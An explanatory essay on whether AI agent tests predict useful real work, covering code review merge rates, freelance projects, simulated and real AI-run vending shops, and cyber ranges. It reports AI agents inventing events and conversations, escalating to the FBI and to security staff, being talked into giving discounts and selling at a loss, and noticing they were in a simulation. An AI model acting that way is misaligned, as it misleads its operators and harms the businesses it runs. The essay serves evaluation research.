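An agent can behave as honestly in deployment as it did in a test and still produce work nobody wants to use. Test scores predict useful work only if the examiner rewards what an employer or customer cares about. The clearest evidence comes from programming, because a programming test can use real software as its environment.

### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

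SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, simulates very little. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix. A program then checks the agent's repair by running tests that came with the real fix.

In the projects themselves, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared this standard with passing the tests. In 2025 its staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 fairly large tasks. The code passed the tests on 38 percent of them, but none of it was ready to merge.

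For a larger study in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 changes by five models, the latest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

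This gap comes from the scoring, because both scores are for the same code from the same sandbox. By comparison, when Seshadri and colleagues replaced simulated customers with American participants, the agent's success rate fell by only about 5 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that realistic scoring can matter more than a realistic environment.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the bug properly or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a good fix in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 bugs and found this mistake on only one. It does happen elsewhere because, as OpenAI points out, programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different but valid solution.

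The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. A model with a merge rate of 34 percent would score 42 percent if the true figure were 81 percent, and 62 percent if it were 55 percent. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do. Buyers may worry more that GPT-5's code was of clearly lower quality than that of Anthropic's models, because a fault that affects some models more than others can change their ranking.

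### Building the maintainer's judgement into the test

Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, has tried to make a test that scores code as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks made by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. Every task has "blockers", which are criteria a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept it, and lesser criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

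One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, so no test of the output could have caught this. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. A blocker caught the fault, which would have caused no trouble on the day of the merge but might have taken someone an afternoon to deal with a year later.

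In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard with 43 percent more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. A thorough agent does what a good programmer would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
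| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

A month later, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new version.

The two versions rank the eight models in the table similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but SWE-2 drops from third place to sixth. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 11 points to 28. It is impossible to say how much of this comes from the stricter scoring, because the tasks changed too. For example, the new reference solutions alter 89 percent more lines of code. METR's experiment changed only the judge, so it is better evidence about scoring.

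FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than that of maintainers. In 80 percent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in that code. METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes their projects had accepted. If a test holds models to a higher standard than people, its scores will understate how much of the models' work would be merged, though it may still rank the models well. Checking this would require maintainers to review both passing and failing solutions without knowing the scores.

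Lu and colleagues compare the test's accuracy with that of other tests, but not consistently. In one place they report 81 percent fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. In another they report 81 percent fewer misclassifications of every kind than other leading tests.

### Projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies a client's standard to many other kinds of work. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations and architectural drawings. An agent receives the client's original brief and files, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

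The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, when leading models passed more than 70 percent of SWE-bench Verified. About a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The index uses realistic briefs and finished products, but the agent can't ask the client a question, show a draft or make corrections after a complaint. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that depend on such conversations. With a real client, one more revision might make some near misses acceptable, but repeated changes to the brief might turn acceptable work into failures. The 41.3 percent therefore measures how often the model can match a professional from written instructions alone, not the share of freelance work it could take over.

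### A simulated shop and real ones

Customers can interrupt, bargain and lie, and people who design a test of an agent that runs a business have to decide how much of this to include. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, included none of it. Models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered goods by email and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using facts about real wholesalers.

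The program simulates customers with an equation. For each product, it starts from a normal level of sales and adjusts it for price, weekday, season, weather and the variety on offer. Suppose a can of cola normally costs $2 and each 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent. An agent that charges $2.20 would then sell about 15 percent fewer cans. The simulated customers can respond to a price only by buying more or less.

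Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that went wrong. In one run, Claude treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees could message the agent, nicknamed Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it lost money. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents were managing seven machines at several companies, and none had made a meaningful profit. The simulation had anticipated only some of their failures:

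| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believing in things that had not happened | Thought orders had arrived early | Invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee |
| Escalating when something went wrong | Tried to contact the FBI | Sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff |
| Giving discounts on request | Could not arise | Frequent, and resumed days after the agent announced their end |
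| Selling below cost to please customers | Could not arise | Sold metal cubes at a loss |
| Accepting absurd offers | Could not arise | Gave $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 |

The failures in the first two rows come from working alone for a long time, which the simulation reproduced. The others occur only when there is a customer who can talk. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson likewise calls human customers the biggest reason for the difference in performance. Andon Labs attributes the agents' generosity to their training as helpful chatbots. If that is right, chatbots and good shopkeepers differ most in how they respond to customers in conversation, which the simulation left out.

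No model did both the simulated and the deployed job under matching conditions, so the difference in profits is weak evidence about the simulation. Part of the difference may also come from scoring. Vending-Bench counts unsold stock at its wholesale price, which can overstate how well a shop with many unsold drinks is doing. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than the agent had at the start.

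The real shops were not typical either. Their customers worked at AI companies and similar places, and most days somebody tried to trick the agent. Andon Labs accepts that this may "sacrifice some realism" in exchange for finding faults sooner. Customers in an ordinary office would probably make fewer requests like the one for a $1 Tesla. The live tests show what can go wrong with these customers, but estimating how often the same faults would occur with others requires further argument.

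A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that results improved and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also had an AI manager, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the required checks helped a great deal and the manager may have been a hindrance. Customers could still talk the agents into mistakes. Both Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that American law forbids such contracts.

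Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version of the simulation that incorporates these lessons. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. In another simulation, *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that reorders stock by fixed rules. This comparison is useful because a profit in a simulation may only mean that the simulated business was easy to run.

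Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs' project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. One reason for moving further into real business, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), is that models had begun to notice that they were in a simulation, which made it unclear how they would treat real customers.

### A test network without defenders

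Security researchers rely on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far an AI agent can get in an attack, because letting one attack a working company would be irresponsible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, which simulates a small company network with weak defences. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

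The institute then built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports twelve runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

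Some conclusions hold despite these gaps. The Astra models can get through a hardened network by routes that nobody planted for them, and adding a security team would not make that false. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports a similarly worded earlier claim by the institute, that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

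Sol's failures are also informative, because leaving out something that would make a test harder weakens the evidence from successes but not from failures. If Sol could not get through a network that nobody was defending, it presumably would not have got through the same network with defenders present, at least with the same time and resources.

The success rate does not carry over to a real company. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 74 to 100 percent, but only for this undefended network. In an invented example, an attack takes ten steps that defenders could notice, and they stop it if they notice any of them. If they notice each step 2 percent of the time, the attack succeeds in about 82 percent of attempts. If they notice each step 20 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 11 percent. Runs on an undefended network don't measure how often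 defenders would notice a step, so they can't be used to choose between these figures. Even the ranking of two successful models could change against defenders, because the undefended network does not penalize a fast, conspicuous attacker.

Because a setup error gave the model more access than the institute had intended, its success does not show that it could have gained that access by itself.

Defensive work allows more direct tests. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using models to look for faults in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Engineers could confirm and repair such a fault, so the value of finding it didn't depend on how well a simulation matched reality. The exercise was not designed to measure how often a model working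 alone would find further faults.

### Errors in the network and errors in the task

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, separates two sources of error in the simulated networks used to train defensive agents. The word "realism" tends to blur them. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated and the real network, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into a task for an agent, and covers the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and how its turns relate to events on the network.

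The lack of a security team in the institute's range is part of the virtualisation gap. A lack of office workers in a test of a defensive agent would be too, because an agent can score perfectly by blocking everything if nobody in the simulation is trying to use the network.

A perfect copy of the network would still leave the modelling gap. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scoring rule: an agent loses 2 points when an attacker controls a computer, loses 1 for restoring a computer and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls a particular computer. An agent that thinks one turn ahead, and assumes that restoring always works, should restore the computer only if

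0.1 − 2*p* < −1

or when *p* is above 0.55. The threshold is the same for the payroll server and for the screen that shows the canteen menu.

In many turn-based simulations, the attacker waits while the defender decides. On a real network, an agent that takes a minute to choose gives the attacker a minute to act. A designer could eliminate the virtualisation gap by connecting the agent to a company's live systems and still misjudge the agent by getting the timing or scoring wrong. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, since it uses real code but doesn't judge solutions by the maintainer's standard.

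### What controlled and live tests can each support

The main objection to testing agents on real work, which would include what sandboxes leave out, is that live results are hard to compare. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of agents' test environments, point out that nobody can reproduce a real environment exactly. An agent that searches the live web today may find a page that was missing yesterday, when another agent took the same test, and might score higher only because of that page.

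Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, reply that the two kinds of test support different claims. To learn which of two models is better, a tester should give both the same tools, instructions, budget and environment, such as a fixed collection of web pages. The result holds under those conditions but may not hold under others. When a company is choosing between two complete products, each developer may supply its own tools, and the test may use live conditions as long as the tester reports them with the claim. To find out whether a result is robust, testers should vary the conditions according to a plan made beforehand.

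This settles much of the dispute, but it doesn't show how sandbox results relate to performance in deployment. A controlled test can rank two models very precisely on a task that doesn't predict how well they do real work. Zhu and colleagues treat this predictive link as a separate requirement, and only evidence from real work can meet it. Li, Jin and colleagues found that researchers have well-established methods for checking that test environments work correctly, but have studied the environments' fidelity much less.

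A company can keep some comparability in a live test by randomly assigning each incoming customer to one of two agents during the same weeks, so that changes in demand, the web or the weather affect both equally. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 45 percent, the company would need about 1,560 customers for each agent. All of Andon Labs' vending machines had served a little over 500 people by August 2025. A sandbox can run the required number of trials overnight.

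Most reports from the field lack even this kind of comparison because several things change at once. Claudius made more money in its second phase, but it also had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Its customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of demanding discounts. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement.

People also tend to give better agents harder work, which can hide progress completely. In this invented example, a company replaces its agent and begins to trust the new one with difficult requests:

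| | Old agent | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on easy requests | 80% | 85% |
| Success on hard requests | 40% | 50% |
| Share of requests that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success | 76% | 67.5% |

The new agent does better than the old one on both kinds of request, but its overall record is worse. A manager who saw only the bottom row would therefore want to return to the old agent.

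Random assignment prevents this only if people let it cover all their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own projects, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it, but the tools they used are now long out of date. In a follow-up, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though neither figure differed reliably from zero. METR distrusted these estimates because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Random assignment therefore missed tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time.
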